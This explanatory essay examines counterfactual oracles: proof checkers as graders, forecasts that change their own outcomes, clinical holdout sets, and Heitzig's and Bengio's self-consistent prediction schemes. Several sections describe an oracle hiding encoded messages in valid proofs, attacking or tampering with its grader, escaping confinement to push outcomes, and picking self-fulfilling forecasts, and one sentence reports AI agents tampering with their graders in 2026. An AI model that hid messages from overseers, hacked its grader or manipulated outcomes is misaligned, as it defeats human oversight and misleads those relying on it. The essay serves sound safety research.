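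AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs in large quantities. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) explains the result using two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. The determinant of an n × n table is a sum of n! products, some with minus signs, and there are shortcuts for computing it. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs, and the theorem shows that it has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. An internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into Lean, a formal proof language with its own checker. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) puts the Lean version at about 73,000 lines. According to the Chinese news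 report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI released another proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean.

Such systems also formalise older mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes Claude's Lean version of the theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify.

These systems' work shows that a grader already exists for this kind of question, although none of them is a counterfactual oracle, because people read their answers and nobody erases those answers in order to reward the systems. The developers of Lean run a public leaderboard where software verifies every submitted solution.

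### How far to trust a proof checker

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker can be a small program that other software has verified, so it is very hard to get a false proof past it.

How hard it is to get a false proof past the checker depends on whether the checker has bugs. A commenter on Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) first guessed that good software has one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. At the revised rate, a checker of 1,000 lines has about a 10% chance of containing an error. An entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested using several checkers, or choosing one at random. If all of them have to accept the proof, a false proof gets through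 only if it exploits a flaw in each.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not make a secure proof checker impossible. Another commenter objected that it does, but confused checking proofs with finding them. Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given system, so a program that searches for proofs will sometimes fail. A checker only has to test each step of a finished proof, which other commenters compared to parsing a simple language.

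A more practical weakness is that the checker tests only the exact statement it is given. Suppose Alice asks for a box whose edges and diagonals are all whole numbers, but forgets to require that the edges be longer than zero. A box of size zero satisfies her formal statement, so a proof that uses it earns full marks. She therefore has to read the statement carefully, though not the proof. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it listed the formal statements separately. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, this let a reader compare twelve statements with the intended theorems instead of working through 249 pages.

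The distinction mattered a month later, when OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested, and OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize. Alice is better placed with an oracle because she writes the formal statement herself before it answers.

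### Hidden messages in proofs

Even a valid proof of the right statement may be unsafe to read. Christiano's post imagines a very intelligent machine that hates its owner and has to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof might be correct and also contain an encoded threat that tricks the owner into giving the machine more influence. Armstrong also pointed out during the contest that anyone can hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps, and that a reader would struggle to tell which ones the argument needs.

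A proof has a lot of room for such messages. Twenty lemmas that do not depend on one another can appear in 20! orders, so the choice of order can convey about 61 bits. A low-bandwidth oracle choosing from 32 answers can convey five. If every line of a 73,000-line proof allowed one arbitrary choice between two alternatives, the proof could carry about 1,500 words of English.

Squared error makes the honest mean better than any other answer, but a proof checker gives every valid proof the same score. A counterfactual oracle therefore neither gains nor loses by including a message in a valid proof, and the reward does not determine which valid proof Alice will read.

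The usual remedy is to ask for the shortest proof and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically. Only one proof fits that description, so the oracle can't hide anything in its choice of proof. But the checker can't easily confirm that a proof is the shortest. It could try every shorter string of symbols, but a commenter on Christiano's post thought this impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ strings, which is enough only for proofs of about nine characters. A contestant suggested that the oracle also give the checker a second proof, which nobody would read, showing that the first is the shortest. For a hard theorem, even the shortest proof of this kind would probably be too long to check, however intelligent the oracle is.

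Alice can get most of the benefit by putting length into the score. If L is the longest proof she will accept and |o| is the length of the answer, she can use

S(o) = 1 − |o|/L for a valid proof, and 0 otherwise

Every unnecessary lemma now lowers the oracle's reward, so its best answer is the shortest proof it can find, and nobody has to show that no shorter one exists.

Christiano wanted a stronger procedure, one that would work even on a machine that wished to do harm. A filter checks each proof and tells the owner only whether the machine found one. The owner asks one copy of the machine for a proof of length 1, the next copy for a proof of length 2, and so on until a copy succeeds, then determines the proof bit by bit in the same way. Each copy gets what it wants most if it finds a proof and is destroyed if it fails. Random constraints on the proof speed this up. Each constraint excludes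 about half of the possible proofs, so 30 constraints reduce 2³⁰ possible proofs to about one. Christiano estimated that 80 questions would be enough for a proof of length one trillion.

He later wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The copies might all reason alike, in which case some could claim to have found nothing, accepting their own destruction so that a later copy could deliver a proof containing a message. Scoring by length has the same weakness. It discourages padding only if the oracle's sole goal is the reward in its own episode. An oracle with wider aims might give up a little reward to get a message out.

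The objection has less force when nobody needs to read the proof. A mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true, but someone who uses a software library only needs to know that it cannot crash in a certain way. The checker can report that the proof is valid and then delete it, so people read only one bit. Software verification may be a safer use of such an oracle than mathematics if people wrote the software. If the oracle also writes the program, running it could do harm, and the proof protects only against the faults that the formal statement mentions.

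### Answers that need a reader

Much of what people most want from a clever adviser cannot be graded this way. When he announced the contest, Armstrong warned that users would have to give up long discussions about what a question means. A follow-up question depends on the previous answer, and after an erasure nobody has read that answer. Alice can include the follow-ups she foresees in the same episode, but she can't ask about a point that surprised her.

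Open-ended advice fails for a different reason. One contestant proposed asking "What is good?" and was told that a machine could score the answer only if somebody had already defined "good". Several others wanted a list of the best questions to ask, and Armstrong asked how anyone would reward such a list without seeing it. Another contestant hoped the oracle would find new phenomena in existing astronomical data, but admitted having no automatic way to tell a discovery from a trivial pattern.

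An explanation is good if it helps a reader understand something, so testing it requires a reader. A language model could read the hidden explanation and grade it. This would make many more questions gradable, but the grader would have more weaknesses to exploit. The oracle's best answer would be whatever the model graded highest, which could be a confident falsehood or an odd string of words that happened to score well. The contestant who proposed predicting future forum posts saw a similar danger in using a learned model to measure the similarity of two texts, and suggested switching to a simpler measure if the oracle exploited the learned model.

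### Can an answer attack its grader?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the grader. Wei Dai's doubts about this assumption began with an objection from Alex Turner in the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Turner argued that making a grader hard to hack has the same problem as confining a dangerous AI in a box, because the system is still looking for ways to do harm.

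Dai at first replied that a grader offers very little to attack if it only stores the answer and measures its distance from an independently produced outcome. Dai thought this should be much less risky than letting people read the answer before they decide on the reward.

This reply is persuasive for share prices, where the grader subtracts one number from another and squares the result. It is weaker for other kinds of answer. A proof checker has to parse a long text that the oracle wrote, a language model acting as grader has to interpret one, and the grader in the mouse example has to run the oracle's own code. That code must run in a sealed environment with no access to the recorded lifetimes or the part of the machine that stores the score.

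Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small adjustments that improve the score in the current episode. Christiano, by contrast, saw nothing in it that would steer an oracle toward hacking the grader. The real uncertainty is whether the trained system will pursue what the training rewarded, a question known as inner alignment. Dai described two possible systems, one that tries to make its answer close to the outcome and another that tries to make the grader report a small error. As long as neither tampers with anything, they give the same answers and earn the same scores, so training cannot select for one over the other.

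Dai then realised that even the better-behaved system might be dangerous. Suppose the oracle forecasts a share price of 80 and the price is heading for 50, a squared error of 900. A system whose goal is a small reported error would try to change the grader's report to zero. A system whose goal is an answer close to the outcome would leave the report alone, but it could achieve that goal by breaking out of its box and pushing the share price up to 80. Alice needs a system that tries to match the outcome while treating the outcome as beyond its control, even if it could change it. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would reliably produce one.

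In 2026, AI agents tampered with the systems that graded them. A simple grader is still worth having because it removes the easy attacks, so the oracle would have to escape its confinement to cheat. But the grader can't protect Alice if the oracle does escape.

### When the outcome is unclear

A grader can also work perfectly and still reward an answer to the wrong question. One contestant, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters gave a low probability because they thought lasting peace was unlikely. The countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later, and the question resolved as yes.

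Suppose there is a 5% chance of a lasting treaty and a 20% chance of one that soon collapses. If Alice asks whether the countries will sign a treaty, the oracle's best answer is 25%. If she takes this as the chance of peace, her estimate will be five times too high. An oracle that guessed what she meant and answered 5% would have an expected squared error of 0.2275, compared with 0.1875 for 25%. Training would therefore teach the oracle to answer the question as worded and ignore her purpose.

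Alice could instead ask whether a panel will judge the countries to be at peace. Then the oracle has to predict the panel as well as the countries. If the panel would count a short-lived treaty as peace 30% of the time, the best answer is 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 11%, and she cannot tell how much of this reflects the countries and how much the panel. The panel must also reach its verdict without seeing the forecast, which might sway it in an unclear case. The contestant's plan had people settle the outcomes first, then reveal the oracle's probabilities and calculate the score themselves. It would be safer to let a machine calculate the score, so that nobody sees the probabilities while the reward is still undecided.

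A better solution is to split the question. Alice can ask for the probability that the countries will sign a treaty this year, and for the probability that they will sign one this year and still be observing it twelve months later. A single draw can cover both questions, though the episode may now last two years. In an ordinary read episode she would get 25% and 5%, and could see that if the countries sign a treaty, it will probably fail.

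## How far is the world where nobody read the answer from the one where it is used?

A counterfactual oracle's answer is, as Armstrong put it in the *Contest*, "about another world, that we don't inhabit". How much this matters depends on the question. Nobody can delay an eclipse by reading a forecast of it, but a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank. For a quantity F, the gap is the difference that reading the answer makes to its expected value:

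gap = E(F | people read the answer) − E(F | E)

The oracle's best answer is o = E(F | E), so the gap is also the average amount by which a perfect answer turns out wrong once people have read it. The expected squared error in a read episode has two parts:

E((F − o)² | people read o) = Var(F | people read o) + gap²

The variance is ordinary uncertainty, present even without a gap. In the earlier share-price example it was 600, a typical miss of about 24. If it stays at 600 when people read the forecast, a gap of 5 raises the squared error only to 625, and Alice would hardly notice it in a single forecast. Over many forecasts, she would notice a gap that always points the same way, because the chance errors cancel out. Averaged over 100 forecasts, the chance error shrinks to about 2.4 while the gap is still 5.

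### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small example in which the gap is the only source of error. They invented 26 companies and trained a counterfactual oracle to predict each one's profit. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 for the company in question and a 0 for each of the others.

If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned if nobody had seen the forecast, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after the oracle announces 6. The table shows the results when a perfectly trained oracle announces its answers.

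| Company | Unread profit, and the oracle's answer | Profit after people read the answer | Gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| 13 | 13 | 16.9 | 3.9 | 15.21 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 26 | 12.5 | 16.25 | 3.75 | 19.1 |

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those fell to zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke report that its error in read episodes did not. Under their profit formula, that error should settle at about 19.1, because the gap is 0.3 times the unread profit and the average squared profit is 212.5 (0.3² × 212.5 ≈ 19.1).

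Training on unread episodes still made the oracle more accurate in read ones. An oracle that answered zero for every company would have a mean squared error of about 104 in read episodes, so learning the unread profits removes about four-fifths of the error. If Alice knew the two percentages, she could multiply each answer by 1.3 to get the right profit, provided the public saw only the original answer. Publishing 7.8 instead of 6 would raise the profit to 8.88. Only a forecast of 10.5 would still be correct once published, and such self-consistent answers have other problems.

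Outside a toy example, Alice doesn't know the percentages, but she can estimate the gap. Answers are erased at random, so her questions form a randomised experiment. Suppose she asks 10,000 questions like the one about the share price, with an erasure probability of 1%. She compares the average miss in about 9,900 read episodes with that in about 100 erased ones. The margin of error is about 4.8, almost all of it due to the small erased group, so she could barely detect a gap of 5. She should do this separately for each kind of question, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel in an overall average.

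### What makes the gap wide or narrow

Past facts have no gap. Neither do eclipses, or the validity of a proof. For most other questions, the gap depends on who reads the answer and what they expected beforehand. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, separates the two:

gap = w · (o − b)

Here b is the figure readers expected before they saw the answer o, and w measures how strongly their reaction moves the outcome. Suppose readers expected a company to earn 100 and the oracle answers 80.

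| What the oracle forecasts, and for whom | w | Profit after people read "80" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's profit, fixed but unpublished | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Next year's profit, for one small investor | 0.02 | 79.6 | −0.4 |
| Next year's profit, for lenders who then withdraw credit | 0.5 | 70 | −10 |
| Next year's profit, for managers who then fix the cause | −0.5 | 90 | +10 |

The lenders' reaction is self-confirming because a bad forecast brings bad results. But the oracle's answer already matched the unread world, so the reaction makes the outcome worse than the forecast. The managers' reaction is self-defeating and pulls the profit back towards what people had expected. The last three rows concern the same quantity, so Alice can change the gap between the two worlds by choosing who sees the answer. Keeping it to herself narrows the gap if she is a small investor, but does little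 if she runs the central bank.

The gap also widens with time. Nobody has time to act on a forecast of the price one minute from now. Over a year, lenders react to the forecast, suppliers react to the lenders, and each reaction prompts others. If each month's reaction is half the size of the last, the twelve reactions add up to about twice the first, but if each is 10% larger than the last, the total is about 21 times the first.

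When o equals b, the gap is zero no matter how powerful the readers are, because the answer gives them no reason to change their plans. *Predicting perverse donors* makes a similar point with two surprising forecasts. The owner of a company worth $1 million, which makes $100,000 a year in profit, asks an AI for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may well give up and close the business. If it is $10 million, the owner looks for the one project that could earn that much, cancels the others and puts everything into it. Reactions like these are not proportional to the surprise, and no simple formula would predict them.

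A counterfactual oracle would answer ten million only if the company were on course to earn that much without anyone hearing the forecast. The answer would be honest, but the owner might still back the wrong project and lose the money. Surprising forecasts are the most worth having, but they are also the most likely to describe conditions that change once people read them.

Many forecasts change the outcome far less when people read them. The same post describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but, on hearing any forecast of the donation, replaces it with one for a pound less than the forecast. A counterfactual oracle would answer £1,000,000, and the donor would give £999,999. (An oracle whose forecast had to come true would have to say zero.) Real donors are usually less swayed by forecasts, since they have a budget and a purpose in mind. The post's exceptions include close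 political contests, where a small push can decide the result, and questions such as which share on an exchange is the most undervalued, where the answer amounts to advice to buy.

### What is in the unread world?

The world where nobody read the answer is much closer to the one where it is used than a world without oracles would be. In the unread world, Alice still has an oracle, has asked it a question and knows that she lost the answer. She has also read its answers to thousands of other questions, some of which may bear on this one. Other people have oracles too, and their answers still reach the market.

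What Alice does after an erasure also affects the price the oracle predicts. If she normally trades on the forecast and refuses to trade without one, the oracle will predict a price formed without her trades. If she hires human analysts to replace the lost answer, it will predict a price that reflects their report. A commenter on *Predicting perverse donors* observed that this kind of prediction requires users who "won't act too strangely" in the counterfactual world. Alice can meet this condition by deciding in advance to respond to an erasure much as she would have acted if she had never thought of asking.

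Some precautions widen the gap between the two worlds. In the discussion under the *Contest*, one participant suggested that after losing an answer about the next N days, users should consult no oracle at all for N days, and that "erasure insurance" could compensate them. The proposal was meant to stop messages from passing backwards through a chain of oracles. But every answer would then describe a period in which Alice had no oracle for anything and had just received an insurance payment. That wouldn't matter for a weather forecast, but it could make a forecast of her own firm's profits badly misleading.

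### Why Alice must not ask again

Alice has to wait, as already noted, before repeating a lost question, and this applies even if she asks a different oracle. To show why, Armstrong and O'Rourke write E₁ for the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ for the erasure of the second's. Alice wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome if neither oracle influences it. But the first oracle's reward depends on what happens after E₁ alone, so its best answer is E(F | E₁). If she always asks a second oracle after losing the first answer, and each answer has the same chance ε of erasure, then

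E(F | E₁) = (1 − ε) · E(F | E₁, not E₂) + ε · E(F | E₁, E₂)

At ε = 1%, the world she wants to hear about has a weight of only 1%, and the other 99% goes to a world in which she read the second oracle's forecast.

Suppose the company earns 6 when nobody hears a forecast. If Alice never asks a third time, the second oracle answers 6, and when she announces this, the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. In an ordinary episode, Alice reads 7.78, mistakes it for the profit the company would earn if nobody heard a forecast, and announces it. The company then earns 8.87.

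Now suppose she keeps asking copies of the same oracle until one of the answers gets through. One copy's forecast then always reaches the public, so each copy has to predict the effect of announcing a forecast like its own. If they all answer o, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6 · o, and the answer is right only at 10.5. This closes the gap but also removes the protection that erasure gave. If every copy forecast a worthless share, the company would collapse after the first announcement, and the grader would give full marks to every copy whose answer it had hidden.

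### Does a rare erasure pick out a strange world?

With ε at one in a thousand or less, it may seem that the oracle is describing a freak event. If something very unlikely has just happened, perhaps other unlikely things have happened too. Bayes' rule shows when this worry is justified. For any state of the world w at the time of the draw,

P(w | E) = P(E | w) · P(w) / P(E)

If the draw is independent of everything else, P(E | w) and P(E) both equal ε and cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves P(w | E) = P(w). The market, the weather and Alice's situation are therefore as likely to be in any given state before an erasure as before an episode in which the answer is read, whether ε is one in ten or one in a billion.

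The draw is made by a physical machine, which can fail. Suppose a fault or an intruder triggers an erasure once in a million questions. At ε = 1%, these false erasures make up about one in 10,000 of all erasures. At ε = one in 100,000, the figure Christiano used, they make up about 9%, and at one in a million, half. If such an intrusion tends to come with a market crash that cuts the share price from 80 to 50, the oracle's best answer at ε = one in a million would be 65. Alice should therefore keep ε far above the rate of such faults and have the grader reward the oracle only when a record of the draw itself confirms the erasure.

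The rarity of erasures also affects what people do after the draw. When erasures happen every few days, users treat them as routine. If one happened every ten years, Alice's colleagues might suspect sabotage, call in engineers and stop trading until they understood what had happened. The oracle would then have to predict a week that included this reaction.

The random selection that Christiano recommends in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* does not remove this problem. It prevents the learner from telling graded cases from the others, but it cannot make their outcomes the same, because people read the answer only in the ungraded cases.

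### Withholding medical risk scores

Hospitals already face a version of this problem. A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to suffer some harm, such as a heart attack, and doctors treat the patients with high scores. If the treatment works, fewer of those patients suffer the harm. When statisticians later update the score with these patients' records, the new score underestimates the risk they would face without treatment.

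*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the risk score, the score might settle at 30% as the model is repeatedly updated. That score is accurate because it leads to a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. But the patient needed the stronger treatment that a score of 50% would have prompted.

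Their remedy is close to erasure. Nobody calculates a score for a random group of patients, the holdout set, and doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist. Statisticians then update the score using only data from these patients. The updated score therefore estimates the risk under ordinary care without a score, just as a counterfactual oracle estimates E(F | E). As in Alice's case, the comparison world is not empty, since these patients still see doctors and receive treatment.

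The holdout group has to be random. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against substituting patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, so they differ from the rest. For the same reason, Alice can't use the weeks when she read a forecast and decided to do nothing.

The researchers calculated a size for the holdout group using a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. They imagined a population of five million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, which gives 400,000 pregnancies per version. Using synthetic data modelled on the real study, one method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and another gave 13,313. These are 2.6% and 3.3% of the total, similar to the 2.9% in the rough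 calculation for Alice's 10,000 questions. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little.

They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the harm from imperfect or withheld scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If hospitals never update the score, or update it using all patients, the harm grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the true risks drift over time, since otherwise nobody would need to update the score.

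One of their assumptions is doubtful for oracles as well. The method works best if the scores some patients receive don't affect the care of patients without scores. But doctors who have seen thousands of scores may learn what raises or lowers them and apply this to all their patients. Investors could likewise learn from years of an oracle's forecasts, which would then influence them even in weeks when they saw none. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest treating such lasting changes as part of the drift, or assigning different doctors to patients with and without scores.

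Withholding a score can also hurt people. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing the patients who go without one. A simple random sample gives the most representative data, but doctors would have to withhold scores from patients who never agreed to it. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random gives neighbours equal care, but the sample may be unrepresentative. Volunteers can consent, but they differ from other patients, so the updated score may be less accurate for everyone else.

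How much harm is acceptable depends on the score. In Scotland, the SPARRA score estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors treat it as one consideration among many. Chislett and colleagues think that withholding it would probably do little harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection, and they consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. They also note that if withholding a score would have severe consequences, the score must change outcomes. The gap between the world where nobody reads the score and the one where doctors use it is therefore wide in the cases where withholding the score to keep it accurate is hardest to justify. Holdout sets were not yet standard practice when Chislett and colleagues wrote.

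### Honest forecasts that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecast that is accurate for the world where nobody reads it can still harm patients when it is used. In the paper's example, a clinic gives radiotherapy to all patients with a certain terminal cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

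An invented example shows why the clinic might not notice. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Trained on the old records, the model correctly predicts 70% and 50%. Once the clinic acts on the predictions and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, the rates are 70% and 30%. The AUC, a common measure of such models, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model has improved by this measure, although 20 more in every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

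Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that either a rise or a fall in AUC can indicate harm or benefit, depending on whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted event is a good one. If nobody used to receive a drug against heart attacks and doctors now give it to high-risk patients, a falling AUC suggests the drug is working.

They also prove that if a model's probabilities are correct for each group both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed any group's outcomes. In this report's terms, the model's gap is zero. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is true when the decision is meant to change the predicted outcome. An eclipse forecast also has no gap, but it helps people decide where to travel.

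The clinic could make the same mistake with a counterfactual oracle. The oracle would answer 50% for fast tumours, because that is the survival rate when nobody reads its answer and everyone gets radiotherapy. The clinic would be wrong to take this as the outlook for patients it no longer treats. But erasures would expose the error. Patients whose forecasts nobody saw would still get radiotherapy, and 50% of those with fast tumours would survive, compared with 30% of the fast-tumour patients who went untreated. With 100 patients in each group, that difference is about three times its standard error. A model updated from all the records would instead drift towards 30%, and the clinic would see that as further evidence that treating fast tumours is futile.

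## Can an oracle predict the world in which its answer is read without gaining a reason to manipulate?

The clinic needed to know how its patients would fare once it had acted on the forecast, but a counterfactual oracle would only have predicted how they would fare if nobody saw one. Heitzig objects more generally that anyone who asks a question and intends to read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" will be false. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the answer describes a situation they were never going to be in. Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's freedom to choose how its answers influence the world, but still let them have an influence, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers.

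### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The alternative to E(F | E) is a forecast that already takes its readers into account. For the probability p of an event B, given background facts A, the condition is

P(B | A, answer = p) = p

An answer that meets this condition is self-consistent, meaning it remains correct after the oracle announces it. As Heitzig recounts, the economist Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. But in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that such predictions can exist, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for continuous functions.

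The proof is simple for a single probability. Let g(p) be the chance that the event happens after the oracle announces p, and plot g against p. At p = 0 the curve cannot lie below the diagonal, the line where g(p) = p, and at p = 1 it cannot lie above it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announced probability is the true one. Muth later used the same idea in economics, in his work on rational expectations (1961), and Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied it in machine learning as "performative prediction", the prediction of things that the prediction itself affects.

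In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, the company with an unread profit of 6 earns 4.2 + 0.6p after the oracle announces p. If the oracle keeps replacing its forecast with the profit that the last one produced, the forecasts are

6 → 7.8 → 8.88 → 9.53 → 9.92 → … → 10.5

Each correction covers 40% of the remaining distance, and solving p = 4.2 + 0.6p gives the limit of 10.5 directly. The self-consistent forecast of 10.5 has no error, but announcing it raises the company's profit by 4.5, compared with 1.8 for the inaccurate forecast of 6.

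### When several forecasts would come true

A straight reaction line normally meets the diagonal once, but a curve can meet it several times. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. The more optimistic the answer, the more money and effort the startup attracts. An announced chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true, but 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announced 0.79 instead, the true chance would be slightly lower than 0.79, and repeatedly correcting the announcement would bring it down to 0.1.

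An oracle that must give one number is choosing the founder's future, and her question doesn't specify how to choose. Rewarding accuracy doesn't help. If the event has probability p once she has read the forecast p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The oracle therefore scores equally well whether its answer ruins the company or helps it succeed. If the bleak answer were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the expected error would be only 0.0475, and the oracle would score better by ruining the company. Heitzig considers this a plausible way for a system to acquire a hidden goal, such as a preference for worlds that are easy to predict. Rewarding an oracle for self-consistent answers thus restores the motive to manipulate that erasure removed.

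### Reporting a range

Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that its designers fix in advance. The rule must do more than require that the true probability lie in the set C after the oracle announces C. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to pick one. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

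His stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Write f(C) for the probability that results when readers adopt the set C, and f(∅) for the probability when the oracle declines to answer. The reported set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The answer contains every result that would follow from readers settling on some part of it, and nothing else. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The oracle reports that set, so it doesn't choose between possible answers.

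Heitzig proves that, under two conditions, if the answer has to be an interval, the smallest self-consistent one runs from the baseline a = f(∅) to p*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. First, the reaction curve g must be continuous and never fall as the announced probability rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce a result outside the span of results that the single numbers in the range would produce.

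The interval must contain a, because readers may ignore the answer. It must also contain g(a), because they may settle on a alone, and by the same reasoning it must contain every later term and the limit. It doesn't need to contain anything else, because under the two conditions any reading of the interval produces a result between a and p*.

For the company whose profit would be 6 if no one read the prediction, the interval runs from 6 to 10.5. If investors react to its midpoint, 8.25, the profit is 9.15. For the startup, Heitzig gives a specific reaction curve and a baseline of 0.4. The sequence starts at that baseline and falls through 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14 down to 0.1, so under the two conditions the answer is "between 0.1 and 0.4".

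One end of the interval is therefore close to the answer a counterfactual oracle would have given. The two can differ slightly because f(∅) is the outcome when the oracle refuses to answer, and a founder who learns of the refusal may suspect bad news. She would learn nothing about her company if the answer had instead been erased at random.

The rule is neutral, but its answers can still do harm. If the startup's readers react to the midpoint of the range, 0.25, the chance of success falls to 0.18, less than half of what it would have been if the oracle had given no answer. The range also depends heavily on the estimated baseline. A baseline of 0.79 gives a range from 0.1 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives one from 0.81 to 0.9. An oracle that misreported the baseline by 0.02 could decide which range the founder sees, so the rule removes discretion only if the oracle reports its estimates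 honestly.

The two conditions can also fail. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup, a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls the result back towards 0.4, which violates the second condition. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set is then the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus isolated points up to 0.40. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-consistent number, but here it gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use. He leaves open which rule is better.

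Self-defeating forecasts break the first condition, because g falls as the forecast rises. In the earlier example, the company's managers fix the cause of a bad forecast, so announcing 80 produces 90. Announcing 90 would produce 85, and further corrections zigzag towards 86.7. Heitzig has a separate result for reactions that are linear and depend only on the centre of the reported range. Here it gives a range of 80 to 90, which spans the whole zigzag.

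### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues also want forecasts that account for their own effects. Their system, the Scientist AI, is being developed by the nonprofit LawZero. It combines a trained network called the Predictor, which only estimates probabilities, with ordinary code around it called the Scaffold, which determines what to release.

The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of records. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and those records. Nothing that happens after an answer goes out may affect the score, the updates or the choice of which saved version to keep. If a published forecast precedes a bankruptcy, developers may add the bankruptcy to the records for a later training run, as one more fact to explain. They may not keep or discard a Predictor based on whether its published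 forecasts came true. This rule is demanding because people usually choose forecasters by their track records.

The Predictor must still be able to predict how its answers affect the world, so its training includes questions about interventions. These are written do(answer = q), which means "suppose something outside the Predictor set the released answer to q". Ordinarily, a forecast of 0.1 from a well-informed oracle is evidence that the startup already has hidden problems. If someone typed in the 0.1 instead, it isn't evidence of those problems and can affect the startup only through what readers do next. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that do(answer = q) change the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. To teach it this, they suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the records.

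The Scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(B | A, do(answer = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is self-consistency again. If no number satisfies it, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. If several do, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and one permitted criterion is a lower predicted probability of harm. The Scaffold can also withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be with no answer.

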